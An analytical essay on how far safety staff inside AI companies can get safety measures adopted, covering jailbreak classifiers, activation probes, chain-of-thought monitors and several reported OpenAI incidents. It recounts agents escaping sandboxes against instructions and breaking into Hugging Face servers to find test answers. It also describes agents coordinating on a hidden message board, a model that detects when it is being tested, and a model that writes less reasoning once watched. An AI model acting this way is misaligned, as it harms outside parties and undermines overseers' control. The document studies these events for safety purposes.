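A university researcher can often show that a method reduces cheating in a small model, but usually cannot find out how it would affect Gemini's speed or cost. An insider can, so one useful job for safety-minded insiders is to take good ideas from outside and run the tests that only the company can run.

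Outside work is also easier to adopt when it improves something the company already plans to do. Shah found Redwood Research's work on AI control the most useful outside research. He said Google DeepMind had always planned to monitor its AI systems, but Redwood gave it a better way to judge how well different kinds of monitoring would work. Redwood also gave the company a useful distinction between trusted models, which people are confident are not scheming, and untrusted ones, which might be.

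Insiders can also go wrong by assuming apathy. An executive who opposes a measure because it would delay a profitable launch can always name another requirement that the measure might harm. Insiders who take every such objection at face value could spend years answering them. They should become suspicious if answering one objection with good evidence only ever leads to another.

Shah's patience with slow progress also reflects his view of the danger. He thinks catastrophic misalignment is plausible but has seen no compelling argument that it will happen by default, and he expects fairly ordinary research methods to have a good chance of preventing it. Someone who thinks catastrophe is likely could agree with everything he says about production systems and still think that making a few safety changes at a time is far from enough.

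### More ideas than people to carry them out

Shah told his interviewer, Wiblin, that over the previous year or two his team had increasingly needed people who will take an obvious improvement and get it into the product. The team already has a lot of ideas, and it is harder to implement them without damaging anything else. He therefore now puts more weight on software engineering and less on machine learning research.

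Suppose a safety team has 20 good ideas and can put four of them into the product each year. If it hires a researcher who thinks of five more, it will still implement only four a year, whereas an engineer who raises its capacity to six would give the company two more safety improvements a year.

The engineer still needs some of a researcher's skills. Shah mentioned conceptual ability and research taste, and said implementers have to build good evaluations to test whether their systems work. His preference for implementers depends on the existing ideas being good enough. If none of the 20 ideas would stop a highly capable model that was hiding its aims, a researcher who found a better one would be more useful than an engineer who installed two more of the 20. Shah is fairly optimistic about known methods, so it makes sense for him to hire implementers, but a more pessimistic insider might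 prefer researchers.

### What the safety team may never hear about

A safety team can only fix systems it knows about. One reader of *Ten people on the inside* warned that a company might stop departments from sharing information, and had heard that this already happens to some extent. The ten employees could not then audit risky projects themselves. They would have to persuade someone on each project to do it, and those teams have the most to lose from a bad result.

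Shah thinks information normally travels badly in any fast-moving organisation with more than 1,000 people, even if nobody intends it to, and that such companies have to work hard just to make the problem less bad. He said he might be relying too much on his experience at Google, but he was willing to bet that in a representative group of OpenAI and Anthropic employees, more would mostly agree with him than mostly disagree.

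A secret project run by a small trusted group would be a more serious obstacle. Executives might set one up because they fear leaks or want to seize power. The project's system might be quick to change, since it would have few owners and perhaps no customers. But the ten could change it only if at least one of them belonged to the group, and executives who wanted to move aggressively would have strong reason to leave them out.

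### Where changes are easier

One reply to Shah was that the ten would mostly work on internal deployments, the models that a company's own staff use. These face fewer constraints than a public product. For example, a monitor for the company's coding agents does not have to handle millions of customers, and the company can start using it without waiting for a launch.

Shah's exception for monitoring internal use after the fact fits this reply, and he suggested that Shlegeris's ten employees could combine such monitoring with analysis that the rest of the company found useful. In the interview with 80,000 Hours, he also said that a misaligned model could more easily cause problems inside the company, where it has many permissions, than outside, where it has no access to its own weights. Internal systems, which are the easiest to change, may therefore also be where misalignment is most dangerous.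 The ten employees could do a lot without changing the public product.

According to the same reply, Shah relied too heavily on Google, which has more complicated production systems than most companies. That was a fair point in January 2025, but it has weakened as other developers have grown. Anthropic, for example, is now well past the size at which Shah expects information to spread poorly.

### What responsible-AI staff have told researchers

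Shah is one person at one company, so it helps to compare his account with researchers' interviews, conducted over years, with people who work on "responsible AI". That work mostly means making AI products fairer, more private and easier to explain. Few of these people work on preventing catastrophe, but they also have to persuade product teams to change things.

For *Where Responsible AI meets Reality* (2020), Rakova, Yang and colleagues interviewed 26 people at 19 organisations, mostly in the United States, in late 2019. Finding an owner was already a common problem, and one interviewee kept running into the question "Whose job is this?" More than half worked on their projects alone, and 11 of the 26 did so on top of their official jobs. Information spread through personal relationships. Most of the organisations acted only under outside pressure, so some employees asked in meetings what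 would happen if ProPublica, an investigative news organisation, found out about a problem.

A later study supports Shah's advice to assume apathy. *Walking the Walk of AI Ethics* (Ali, Christin and colleagues, 2023) draws on 25 interviews, mainly with current and former responsible-AI staff at technology companies. These employees generally found product teams agreeable. One said nobody was antagonistic, but the teams were under pressure to launch and had no time for her suggestions. Product teams often asked for advice only after they had trained a model, when it was hardest to change anything. Frequent reorganisations, which gave one intern three bosses in three months, also broke up the relationships the staff depended on.

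Some interviewees still got changes made by building tools that took little effort to use, or by presenting ethical problems as product flaws. One very rarely said "fairness" or "ethics" to engineers, and instead told them she was there to help them make a better product. Shah similarly advises showing a company that a proposal will not hurt anything else it cares about.

Shah emphasises the engineering difficulty, while the employees interviewed talked more about authority and incentives. Product managers controlled the time and money, and companies judged their staff by measures such as revenue and user numbers. One interviewee often met colleagues who feared that his suggestions would make their models less accurate, but he did not find this in practice. His is only one account, and he worked on earlier systems, but it suggests that companies can overestimate side effects. If so, better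 engineering would solve only part of the problem, and safety staff would also need more authority or colleagues with different targets.

Both sets of interviews probably overrepresent people with strong feelings. Ali and colleagues contacted more than 150 people, and many refused, some because they had signed confidentiality agreements. Responsible-AI staff may also blame a lack of support for failures that had technical causes, while managers at AI companies may use technical problems to explain away a lack of support.

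*Organization Matters* (2025) draws on the experiences of red teamers, people who attack generative AI systems to find their weaknesses. It reports that their effectiveness depended on how companies allocated resources, divided tasks and handled competing priorities. Few earlier studies had examined red teaming in this way.

Responsible-AI work has become more professional since the early interviews. *What We Know about Responsible AI Practices in Industry* (Deng, Balayn and colleagues, 2026) reviews 161 studies, published up to August 2025, of people who do this work. Studies from 2023 onwards describe more official roles and established procedures, and more employees adapting published tools to their own work. Yet more than 120 of the 161 report that companies often give responsible-AI work a lower priority than other AI development. Many also describe leaders resisting it when it would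 cost money or delay a launch.

Deng and colleagues found that responsible-AI staff have more trouble getting support at startups than at large technology companies, because a startup struggling to survive has little time for anything else. Most of those startups were far smaller than OpenAI or Anthropic. Still, a production system simpler than Google's may not help the ten employees much if their company is in a greater hurry than Google.

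## Which cheap safety measures have insiders put into use, and did they work?

Safety staff at Anthropic and Google DeepMind have published detailed accounts of filters they built and deployed. Both filters are meant to detect people who want a model's help with an attack. Both work without altering the model's weights, and Shah considers changes of this kind easier. The accounts give good evidence of the filters' adoption and drawbacks, but much less that they have made a catastrophe less likely.

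### Anthropic's filter against weapons misuse

Anthropic's "constitutional classifiers" are AI models that screen conversations with Claude and block those that would help someone make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. Staff wrote plain-language rules about what to allow, such as help with college chemistry homework, and what to block, then used the rules to generate artificial conversations for training the classifiers. These rules are separate from the constitution that shapes Claude's character.

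Mrinank Sharma and his co-authors reported in *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) that the 2025 version added 23.7% to the compute needed to run the model. It also raised the refusal rate by 0.38 percentage points on a random sample of 5,000 real conversations, which is 19 more refusals.

Anthropic acknowledged that the classifiers made its models more expensive for customers and that refusals of harmless questions frustrated people. In the company's tests, the classifiers reduced the share of jailbreak attempts that succeeded from 86% to 4.4%.

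A year later, *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) described a version that needs much less computation. It starts with a probe, a very small classifier that reads the numbers Claude computes internally while writing an answer. Claude computes those numbers anyway, so the probe adds almost no work. In a month of background trials, the probe passed about 5.5% of real conversations to a larger classifier, and the system combined the two scores to decide whether to block.

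The team built this system in stages and compared the stages. It counted a "high-risk vulnerability" whenever a tester found an attack that got detailed answers to more than five of eight forbidden questions.

| Design | Compute, compared with the 2025 design | High-risk vulnerabilities per million test queries | Share of real queries refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2025 design, which checks questions and answers separately | 100% | 18.7 | 0.073% |
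| One classifier reads question and answer together | 150% | 8.9 | 0.038% |
| A small classifier passes suspicious cases to a larger one | 27.8% | 8.8 | 0.036% |
| A probe passes suspicious cases to a larger classifier | 3.5% | 5.1 | 0.050% |

Researchers have cut the cost of the filter enough that a small safety budget could cover it. If Anthropic had run the classifiers on all the traffic that it spent $2.4 billion serving in the first half of 2026, the old overhead of 23.7% would have cost roughly $570 million, more than twice what ten employees would get with 3% of the company's compute. Anthropic puts the new overhead at roughly 1%, or about $24 million, which is slightly less than the ten would get with Shah's 0.3%. The real bills may be lower, because Anthropic may not run the classifiers on every model.

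The improvement for users is less clear. Anthropic announced that refusals of harmless queries had dropped by 87%, from 0.38% to 0.05%. But when Cunningham and colleagues measured the 2025 design on real traffic, they found a refusal rate of only 0.073%, so the drop to 0.05% is just under a third. The two intermediate designs refused fewer queries than the final one.

The evidence that the final design is more secure is also thin. Testers spent an estimated 1,736 hours on about 198,000 attempts and found one high-risk vulnerability and no universal jailbreak, meaning a single method that gets detailed answers to all eight questions. But if the final design had been exactly as vulnerable as the one before it, and the attempts were independent, testers would have found 1.7 high-risk vulnerabilities on average, and one or none nearly half the time. Even with a system as weak as the 2025 design,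 they would have found one or none about 12% of the time.

The tests may also have missed what the most capable attackers can do. Cunningham and colleagues report that experts outside the main testing programme found universal jailbreaks for the previous design, though this took substantial effort and automated tools.

Anthropic would probably have had some filter without this team. OpenAI had already built a similar system, in which a fast classifier checks whether a conversation concerns a dangerous topic and another that uses more compute examines those that do. The team's work is therefore more likely to have given Anthropic a cheaper or earlier filter than to be the reason it has one at all.

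The team also had far more support than the ten employees Shlegeris describes. The 2026 paper has 29 authors, and Jared Kaplan, one of Anthropic's founders, gave high-level guidance. Fourteen authors worked on infrastructure for the probes and classifiers, which fits Shah's view that safety teams now need people who can get a known idea into a product.

### Google DeepMind's probes for hacking requests

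Google DeepMind's filter is meant to detect people trying to use Gemini for hacking. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels, Shah and four colleagues, 2026) describes what it took to make such a filter good enough for the public product.

They could have had a second language model check every prompt, but using a model about as capable as Gemini could double the cost of an answer. Their best probe performed about as well as a check by Gemini 2.5 Flash or Pro, at less than one ten-thousandth of the cost. When they let Flash decide the 8% of cases where the probe was least certain, errors fell further, although the margin of uncertainty was wide.

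The probe was inexpensive but not easy to put into production. Programmers and security professionals ask many innocent questions that resemble an attacker's, so a filter that stops attackers can easily annoy customers. When the team set the threshold for flagging a prompt, they gave the most weight to avoiding false alarms on ordinary traffic.

Probes that the team had trained on short prompts also did badly on the long documents and large amounts of code that people often give Gemini. Training on long prompts would have raised the training cost more than tenfold, because of limits on how quickly computers can move data in and out of memory. The team instead designed new kinds of probe that could learn from short prompts and still work on long ones. They also trained their probes repeatedly from different random starting points, because some copies were much better than others.

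An outside researcher who tested only short prompts might have concluded that the first probe worked, which supports Shah's point about what outsiders cannot see.

Kramár and colleagues write that their findings informed Google DeepMind's deployment of probes in Gemini, which is good evidence of adoption. They concede that their techniques do not significantly reduce the success of attackers who adapt to the defence. The probes may therefore stop many careless people but few determined ones. This could still prevent much ordinary crime, but determined attackers are probably more likely than careless ones to cause a catastrophe.

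People at several organisations deserve credit for the probes. One of the designs the team tested came from earlier work by Cunningham and other researchers, and Google DeepMind already planned to monitor its systems. The insiders' main contribution was solving the problems involved in turning a known idea into a working product. They published their solutions as a case study that other frontier developers can use.

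### Tests that a model has to pass

Companies also test whether a model behaves well before they give people access to it. Shah told Wiblin that the safety community puts too much emphasis on tests before deployment, though he made an exception for tests of a model's tendency to misbehave.

OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes behaviour that such tests missed. The company had given some staff access to a model that can work alone for very long periods. During one task, the model was told to post its results only on Slack, the company's internal messaging service. It spent an hour finding a weakness in its sandbox and then posted them on a public website. Earlier models had given up at that point, so tests designed around them had not covered this behaviour.

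OpenAI noticed the failures because it was monitoring the model's use. It paused access, built new tests from the failures and trained the model to remember its instructions for longer. It also added a monitor that follows a whole session and can pause it until the user has looked at what the model is doing.

OpenAI then replayed a small set of the situations in which the model had misbehaved. The new safeguards caught considerably more of the bad actions than before, and OpenAI judged the ones they missed to be minor. This is encouraging, but safeguards built from known failures are likely to do well when tested on those same failures. The safeguards also interrupted staff's work unnecessarily, because OpenAI deliberately made them cautious at first.

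OpenAI would have had commercial reasons to fix this model even if nobody there had worried about catastrophe, because few customers would pay for an agent that publishes their work after being told not to.

The company published this account on 20 July 2026 and reported no serious circumvention of the safeguards since staff regained access several weeks earlier. The same day, its investigators found evidence that other OpenAI agents had attacked Hugging Face.

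### What OpenAI missed before the Hugging Face attack

The attack began while OpenAI was testing how well its models could hack. The company ran them as agents in sandboxes without direct internet access and gave them problems from a test called ExploitGym. According to OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report*, the agents got onto the internet through an internal service that supplied software. Agents on separate tasks also used the service to post discoveries for one another. The agents then broke into Hugging Face to look for the answers to the test. Between 10 and 13 July, they ran code on 41 of its production servers and copied four private code repositories.

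OpenAI had several chances to notice beforehand:

- In late May, an internal team saw an agent using a message board and saw agents reaching the internet against the rules.
- On 27 June, a security tool raised an alarm. Responders traced it to an ExploitGym test and found that the agents were using the service as a message board. The on-call staff advised that there was no need to stop the test.
- On 4 July, the agents' activity knocked the service out. Responders found a serious break-in, closed the weaknesses they knew about and rebuilt the service.
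- On 7 July, hacking tests resumed. Agents were back on the internet the next day.

The leaders who handled the break-in did not know about the message board or understand why it mattered, even though other employees had seen it. Shah had warned that information spreads poorly in fast-moving companies, and here that problem contributed to an attack. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reported the company's finding that it had missed several warning signs and failed to act on them.

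Hugging Face disclosed the break-in on 16 July, before OpenAI knew that its own agents were responsible. A new alarm about OpenAI's internal systems went off on 19 July, and investigators connected it to the break-in a day later.

### Would a cheap measure have helped?

OpenAI already had several relevant safeguards but was not using them on these tests. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) and the technical report describe what engineers found when they later checked how those safeguards would have performed.

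| Safeguard | Where OpenAI already used it | What engineers found after the attack |
|---|---|---|
| Monitors that read a model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes down as it works | Many of its most advanced training runs and most internal coding | The current version would have alerted security staff more than a day before the break-in |
| The standard instructions and software that surround a customer's model | ChatGPT and the coding product Codex | In preliminary experiments, the tendency to attack outside systems could fall more than a hundredfold |
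| A second model that reviews risky actions before they happen | Codex | In preliminary experiments, it would have flagged most of the dangerous actions in each run examined |
| Classifiers that detect and block dangerous hacking requests | Products for customers | They would have flagged the high-risk test answers as unsafe |

OpenAI had a good reason to switch off the classifiers. It wanted to measure how well the models could hack, and the classifiers would have blocked the hacking. But a monitor that reads the agents' reasoning and alerts a person doesn't block anything, so the company could have kept it on and still got its test results.

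The monitor also resembles the measures Shlegeris recommends to his ten employees. It needed no new invention, and a single team could have run it and investigated its alarms. The exact cost of covering these tests is unclear, but OpenAI was already paying to monitor much larger amounts of work. The incident is therefore good evidence for his claim that cheap measures can matter, even though nobody had installed this one where it was needed.

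The monitor might not have prevented the attack. OpenAI's estimate is for the system it had in August, and engineers had used what they learned from the attack to improve the monitors they ran on old records, so the version available in early July might have missed more.

An alarm is also useless unless somebody acts on it. On 27 June, staff received an alarm, found the message board and let the test continue. They might have done the same with an alarm from a better monitor, so the attack could still have happened if OpenAI had installed the monitor in May without changing its rules about when to stop a test.

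The estimate is also OpenAI's own. Three outside researchers spent a total of six days on the company's premises studying the agents' behaviour (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026, *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*), but OpenAI itself ran the checks on its safeguards.

It might also have helped if OpenAI had taken a simpler precaution, such as removing the ExploitGym problems most likely to be impossible or rewarding agents for reporting that they could not finish. ExploitGym has 898 problems, including 198 that no OpenAI model had ever solved, and its creators say that some problems may be impossible. Those 198 made up 22% of the problems but 93% of those that the agents discussed on the message board. Stuck agents kept trying increasingly risky methods. Neither precaution would have required much compute, though removing hard problems would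 have made it harder to notice when a new model could solve them.

### What OpenAI changed

OpenAI now requires chain-of-thought monitoring whenever a model at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol uses tools in reinforcement learning or in a test. For Astra-class models, the requirement covers all tool use.

A serious alarm now alerts staff at any hour, and OpenAI expects them to pause the work unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alarm is false. This rule may matter more than the extra monitors because it makes pausing the default. In June, on-call staff could let a test run because they saw no need to stop it.

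OpenAI also tightened the isolation of its sandboxes and is clarifying who can stop a test and who can approve a restart. These changes required much more effort than switching on a monitor would have. OpenAI moved staff to security and alignment and paused some training while they worked. It says the response came at significant cost and delayed its research.

The 30-minute rule also slows research, because every false alarm that staff cannot resolve in time stops an experiment. Suppose the monitors raise ten serious alarms a week and staff can clear eight within half an hour. Two experiments then stop every week, perhaps because of false alarms, and researchers who lose a day's work will want exceptions to the rule.

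### Why it is hard to know who deserves the credit

OpenAI could check its monitors by replaying records of the attack. Successful measures are much harder to assess, because there are usually several possible reasons a company adopted a measure, and nobody can observe a catastrophe that the measure prevented.

Commercial motives are the most obvious alternative explanation. A company that sells AI to businesses does not want news reports that its model helped a terrorist, and it wants filters that are cheap to run and don't interfere with ordinary customers. Anthropic's classifiers and Google DeepMind's probes served these aims as well as safety, so other employees unconcerned about catastrophe might have built something similar.

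Company policy is another possible explanation. Kramár and colleagues quote Anthropic's statement that it could not rule out the need for stricter safeguards under its own rules. Those rules concern models that could significantly help people with basic technical training make weapons of mass destruction. The policy staff who wrote the rules, or the executives who decided to follow them, may deserve some of the credit for the classifiers.

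Suppose another team would have built the same filter nine months later. The team that built it first can then take credit for only nine months of protection, even if the filter stays in use for ten years. If its version is also cheaper, it can take credit for any extra use the company makes of the filter as a result. Both effects can be valuable, but they are much smaller than the filter's total benefit.

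The Hugging Face attack began in an internal OpenAI test that no customer would see, where the company had the least commercial reason to add protections. OpenAI had put several layers of protection on its customers' models but left them off this test. An insider who had extended the monitors to the test in May would have deserved more credit than one who improved a filter on a popular product. If this pattern is common, safety-minded insiders should look for dangerous systems that nobody outside the company is paying for.

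Shah has a more favourable view of insiders in general. He told Wiblin that company safety teams are probably the main influence on what companies do, at a technical level, to make AI safe. He sees more of this work than most people, though he also leads one of the teams. His claim is plausible for the filters above, since outsiders could not have installed them. But installing a measure doesn't show that the safety team is the reason the company has it.

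Companies also choose what to publish. Anthropic's 87% figure is accurate relative to the 2025 number, but someone who read only the announcement would not learn that a later comparison showed a much smaller drop. OpenAI's reports on the attack are more damaging to the company than most corporate publications, which makes their admissions more believable. But Hugging Face had already disclosed the break-in, so OpenAI could hardly have kept quiet about it.

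The hardest problem in judging whether a safety measure worked is that the worst outcomes are rare. Suppose there is a 1% chance each year that someone uses a company's model to cause a catastrophe, and a new filter cuts this to 0.5%. The chance of avoiding a catastrophe for ten years would be about 90% without the filter and 95% with it. Ten years without a catastrophe would therefore provide almost no evidence about whether the filter worked, even though it had halved the risk.

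Counting blocked requests does not measure how much harm a filter prevents. At a refusal rate of 0.05%, a filter stops 500 queries in every million. Most of these probably come from students, researchers and curious people. A few may come from people who want to make a weapon, but they might have failed even with an answer, or found the information elsewhere.

Near misses are a better source of evidence than catastrophes because they happen more often. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, has called on AI companies to log cases of agents misbehaving and to investigate the most serious ones in depth. The Decoder reports that METR wants independent researchers to conduct or at least review these investigations. METR documented dozens of incidents across all the major AI companies in an earlier report.

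Such a log could show how often a monitor caught an agent in time, how often staff noticed only afterwards, and whether the proportions changed when a company added a safeguard. It would also need to record how much the company used its agents and how capable they were, since more incidents might only mean more use. Without outside review, the company's staff would still decide which incidents to include.

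## Can insiders make a company accept large costs?

Some precautions set a company back however good its engineering gets, and the clearest example is waiting before training a model. Leading American developers "are rarely more than a few months apart", Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote in an essay quoted in The Business Times' *‘Beyond our control’*. A six-week delay would use up half of a three-month lead. Ten employees cannot impose such a delay, so they need leverage, meaning some way to make executives prefer the delay to the alternative.

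### What insiders can bargain with

Employees' most direct leverage is the threat to quit. If each researcher who leaves slows the company by 0.1%, ten who threaten to leave together could win safety measures that slow it by up to 1%, but a measure that slows it by 20% would take 200 people. Redwood Research therefore suggests getting more of a company's valuable employees to bargain for safety, even if nobody explicitly threatens to quit.

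In November 2023, after OpenAI's board fired Sam Altman, most of the staff threatened to leave unless he came back, and he returned within days. Ilya Sutskever, who led the company's main safety team and had voted to fire Altman, lost his board seat. This shows that a mass threat to quit can change a company's decision, but this one also deprived the safety team of its strongest advocate.

Job applicants can apply a milder form of this pressure. Amodei asks people who join Anthropic because of some responsible practice to tell the companies they turned down. He says that once a few have done so, those companies almost always take more interest in the practice. Mowshowitz, in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, likes the idea but worries that candidates may name a practice because they think Anthropic wants to hear it. The tactic probably works for practices that a rival can copy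 without giving up much, but few companies would stop training a model to please some applicants.

Evidence is useful for persuading executives who share the insiders' goal but doubt the danger, though it has much less effect on executives who already believe the danger is real and have decided to take the risk.

A formal sign-off rule gives named people a say before a model moves forward. By April 2025, OpenAI had put all its safety governance under a Safety Advisory Group of employees, whose leaders serve one-year terms, according to the newsletter Obsolete. A separate committee of board members, which Altman had left by then, makes recommendations to the full board on critical safety decisions. Sign-off should help even when executives disagree with the safety staff, but only if the executives cannot easily rewrite the rule or reassign the person who applies it.

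Collective statements protect the people who make them, since a company can dismiss three researchers much more easily than 1,000. They are most useful when many employees privately agree but each thinks few others do.

Finally, insiders can tell a regulator or the public what they know. This brings in someone with power over the company, and it works best when the company has broken a specific rule. An employee who only thinks the company is moving too fast may have nothing illegal to report.

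### The promise of 20 percent

In July 2023 OpenAI announced Superalignment, a team that would look for ways to control AI systems smarter than all humans combined. Its leaders were Sutskever, a co-founder of the company, and Jan Leike, a well-known researcher. OpenAI publicly promised the team 20% of the compute it had secured by then, over four years, which was a large cost on paper.

*OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power* (Kahn, 2024) reports that the team never received that share, according to half a dozen people who knew its work. The team got far less, through an ordinary budget that the company reset each quarter. When it asked for extra chips between budgets, executives routinely refused. One source said the shortage held back the team's more ambitious ideas, though the team did publish experiments in which a weaker model supervised a stronger one.

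Most of Kahn's sources said the compute shortage got worse after the fight over Altman, because Sutskever had been the only person on the team with enough standing to argue for its share. One said the team had been short of compute from the beginning. Sutskever and Leike both left in May 2024, and OpenAI disbanded the team of about 25 and reassigned its members. The sources were anonymous and OpenAI did not respond to Kahn, but Leike wrote publicly that his team had sometimes struggled for compute.

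The promise was also vague. One source said that nobody told the team whether it meant 20% in each of the four years, 5% a year, or 1% or 2% at first and most of the rest at the end. Read literally, it covered a fixed amount of compute, which would be a shrinking share of the total as the company grew. Suppose the compute secured by July 2023 equalled one year's use, and the company's total then doubled every year. A steady 5% of the original amount would be 5% of all compute in the first year, 2.5% in the second, 1.25% in the third and about 0.6% in the fourth. Shah's guess for ten employees with no such promise was between 0.3% and 1%.

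OpenAI's Superalignment team had one powerful ally and a press announcement promising it a percentage of the company's computing power. A team in this position needs a commitment to a specific number of chips by a specific date, and someone outside the chain of command to check that the company delivers them.

### Safety teams that OpenAI closed or moved

Superalignment was the first of several OpenAI safety teams to lose their separate existence.

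| Team | What happened | Date |
|---|---|---|
| Superalignment | OpenAI disbanded it after both leaders left | May 2024 |
| AGI Readiness | OpenAI moved its staff to other departments after its leader, Miles Brundage, resigned | October 2024 |
| Mission Alignment | OpenAI disbanded it after 16 months and made its leader, Joshua Achiam, "chief futurist" | February 2026 |
| Safety Systems | OpenAI put it under a joint head of research and safety, and its own head, Johannes Heidecke, left | July 2026 |
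| Preparedness | OpenAI split its work among other teams, according to the Financial Times. OpenAI denies having disbanded it | End of July 2026 |

The leaders of OpenAI's Preparedness team, which assessed whether models could cause a catastrophe, rarely stayed long. OpenAI moved Aleksander Mądry to other work in July 2024, and his successor, Joaquin Quiñonero Candela, had stepped down by April 2025. Dylan Scandinaro, hired from Anthropic in February 2026, ran the team for about five months. A former senior employee told Obsolete that Mądry had at one point been the only person in a safety role with any real power.

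OpenAI's dispute with the Financial Times is mostly about wording. In The Next Web's *OpenAI split up the team that assessed catastrophic model risks* (2026), an OpenAI spokesperson said that the leaders for hacking, biological and chemical risks, and AI self-improvement all report to the head of safety, Saachi Jain. That matches the reported split, except that Jain still oversees all of these areas.

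There is a decent argument for such changes. A central team can end up collecting warnings that nobody acts on, and the staff who write its assessments may work far from those who build the model. Mark Chen, OpenAI's chief research officer, told employees that the July merger would give safety work "an earlier and more direct role" in decisions about models and launches, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI has folded safety into research again*. Shah's account of production systems supports him, because a safety team that joins late finds everything harder to change.

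Safety staff give up independence by staying. They now report to Mia Glaese, the new head of research and safety, who reports to Chen. Chen also wrote in his memo that release cycles "have come down greatly", as aidatumpoint noted in *The Safety Function Gets a New Boss Who Does Not Report*. A safety employee who wants to delay a launch has to take her objection to people whose main job is to produce new models.

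But OpenAI paused some of its most important training within weeks of the reported split, so a company can accept a large cost without a separate team to demand it. Nobody outside the company knows who made that decision, and a company's structure is weak evidence of whether it will accept such costs.

### Pledges that a company can rewrite

A written pledge should help insiders because they can cite it in an argument, but the company can withdraw it. In 2023 Anthropic promised to pause development if its safeguards were not adequate for the models it was building. Version 3.0 of its Responsible Scaling Policy, which took effect on 24 February 2026, replaced that promise with safety roadmaps and risk reports. Under the new version, Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over its competitors.

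OpenAI had already made a similar exception in 2025, when it said it might relax its own requirements if a rival released a high-risk system without them, as Rodriguez (2026) points out in *Why Silicon Valley can’t slow down AI on its own*. She attributes this to competition, since rivals can win over customers, investors and researchers each week that a company holds back.

A company that sincerely wants to reduce risk could defend both changes, because the world may be no safer if it stops alone and a careless rival takes the lead. But executives are also most tempted to cut corners when competition is close, and an insider who invokes either policy then will find that the exception applies. The policy staff who draft such rules can win major commitments when a company adopts them, but the company can remove those commitments in a later version.

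### The letter of July 2026

On 28 July 2026, eight days after OpenAI linked its own agents to the Hugging Face attack, employees of several frontier developers published a joint letter. It launched with 1,134 signatures from staff at OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and other companies (Stan, 2026, *1,134 AI staff ask the US for a way to pace AI*). A later copy has 1,171 signatures.

Most signatories were probably not safety specialists, since the 373 safety staff in the Glass.ai count would make up only a third of the names even if all of them had signed. Companies find it harder to dismiss a complaint that their ordinary engineers share.

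*Pacing the Frontier* (2026) asks the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools that a deliberate slowdown would need. ABC11's *Employees at the world's biggest AI companies are calling for a slowdown* (2026) described it as a plea to slow AI development, but signatories did not have to want a slowdown now, and no company had to give anything up. Anthropic and OpenAI both endorsed the request. The signatories included Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, and Jared Kaplan, a co-founder of Anthropic.

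Support from company leaders helps a petition spread, but it makes the letter weak evidence that staff can push executives into something they dislike. There is a better case that the letter changed what people could say at work, since its 1,100 names show a worried engineer that many others share her concern. John Schulman, a co-founder of OpenAI who is now chief scientist at Thinking Machines, wrote that he signed because the letter helps establish "common knowledge" that companies may need to coordinate.

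Executives soon used the same language. Amodei published an essay called *We Must Pace the Frontier* on 12 September, and Altman agreed within hours. On 29 September the main developers signed a voluntary accord at the White House. Yet eleven weeks after the essay there was no new law or real enforcement, according to Ya Libnan's *AI leaders beg* (2026). The letter may have encouraged the executives, or they may already have been moving toward this position, as the Hugging Face attack had by then given them enough reason to.

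### The pauses of August and September

OpenAI announced on 18 August that it had stopped reinforcement learning for two weeks on the latest models it meant to release. Its largest planned training run stayed on hold for longer. The new security standards caused "significant costs and delays" to frontier research, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026), and many projects had to wait until engineers moved them to safer systems.

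The monitoring alone added an estimated 20% to the cost of the model use it covered. If the ten employees had Shah's 0.3% share of OpenAI's compute, about $150 million a year, they could afford to monitor $750 million of model use at that rate, or 1.5% of the company's projected compute spending for 2026. Only the company's leaders could decide to monitor on the scale that OpenAI now does.

OpenAI attributed the pause to the Hugging Face attack and to early evidence that its next model, Astra, might reach the "Critical" level of hacking ability in the Preparedness Framework. EdexLive's *OpenAI pauses some frontier AI training as model capabilities accelerate* reports that Altman said the company had committed to stepping in when its models' abilities began to outrun its safety work.

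Employees deserve part of the credit for the second reason. Policy staff had defined the Critical level beforehand, and evaluators produced the test result that triggered it. Without the definition, executives would have had to decide during a crisis how much hacking ability was too much. But OpenAI had ample reason to act even without the employees' work. It was preparing to sell shares, 42 state attorneys general were investigating it, and House Democrats had written to it about rogue agents. The attack and the test result came within weeks of each other, so outsiders cannot tell whether the test result alone would have been enough.

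In late September OpenAI paused training of its latest models for the second time in three months, after its agents probed US government websites, according to KQED's *OpenAI Pauses Training of Latest Models After Agents Probed Government Sites*. OpenAI's own report attributed the pause to a different event, in which an agent in training got round its network restrictions on 20 September and contacted an outside chatbot. In both accounts, the pause followed an incident. Staff had been urging executives to pause that month, and the incidents may have persuaded the executives to agree. An insider who has a plan for a pause ready before an accident can shape what the company does afterwards, even if she could not have brought about the pause.

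### The model that OpenAI shelved

GPT-6.1 Astra is a better example of insiders' influence. At the end of September the Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI had shelved the public release planned for October, because the model did not reliably stay within its authorised limits in internal tests. The public had not used the model, so the evidence against releasing it came from OpenAI's own tests rather than from users' complaints.

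Other pressures still make it harder to tell how much influence the safety staff had. OpenAI had paused training only days earlier, and another agent scandal in October would have been very damaging. Customers also dislike agents that exceed their instructions, so the sales staff may have been as worried as the safety staff.

OpenAI handled the previous model differently, releasing the original Astra after the testers said they could not tell whether it was safe. Rodriguez reports that the model could detect about half the time that it was being tested, which makes good behaviour in a test less reassuring. It also wrote down much less of its reasoning when it learned that somebody was reading it.

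OpenAI held back the model that failed a test and released the one whose tests had stopped being informative. Uninformative tests are arguably more worrying, because a test that a model can recognize as a test will miss the failures that matter most. But as a reason for delay, "it broke this rule in these runs" is much easier to defend in a launch meeting than "we can no longer tell". Insiders could prepare by getting the company to agree in advance that an uninformative test counts as a failed one.

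### Anthropic's six-week delay

Anthropic's delay is the only one of these decisions that, by the company's own account, did not follow an accident. The company postponed pretraining, the first and longest stage of training, for its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) reproduces a passage in which Amodei wrote that no incident had prompted this. The company wanted time to protect the model's weights better and to improve its alignment. One reader of that post noted that Anthropic was also moving a significant number of researchers from capabilities to safety work.

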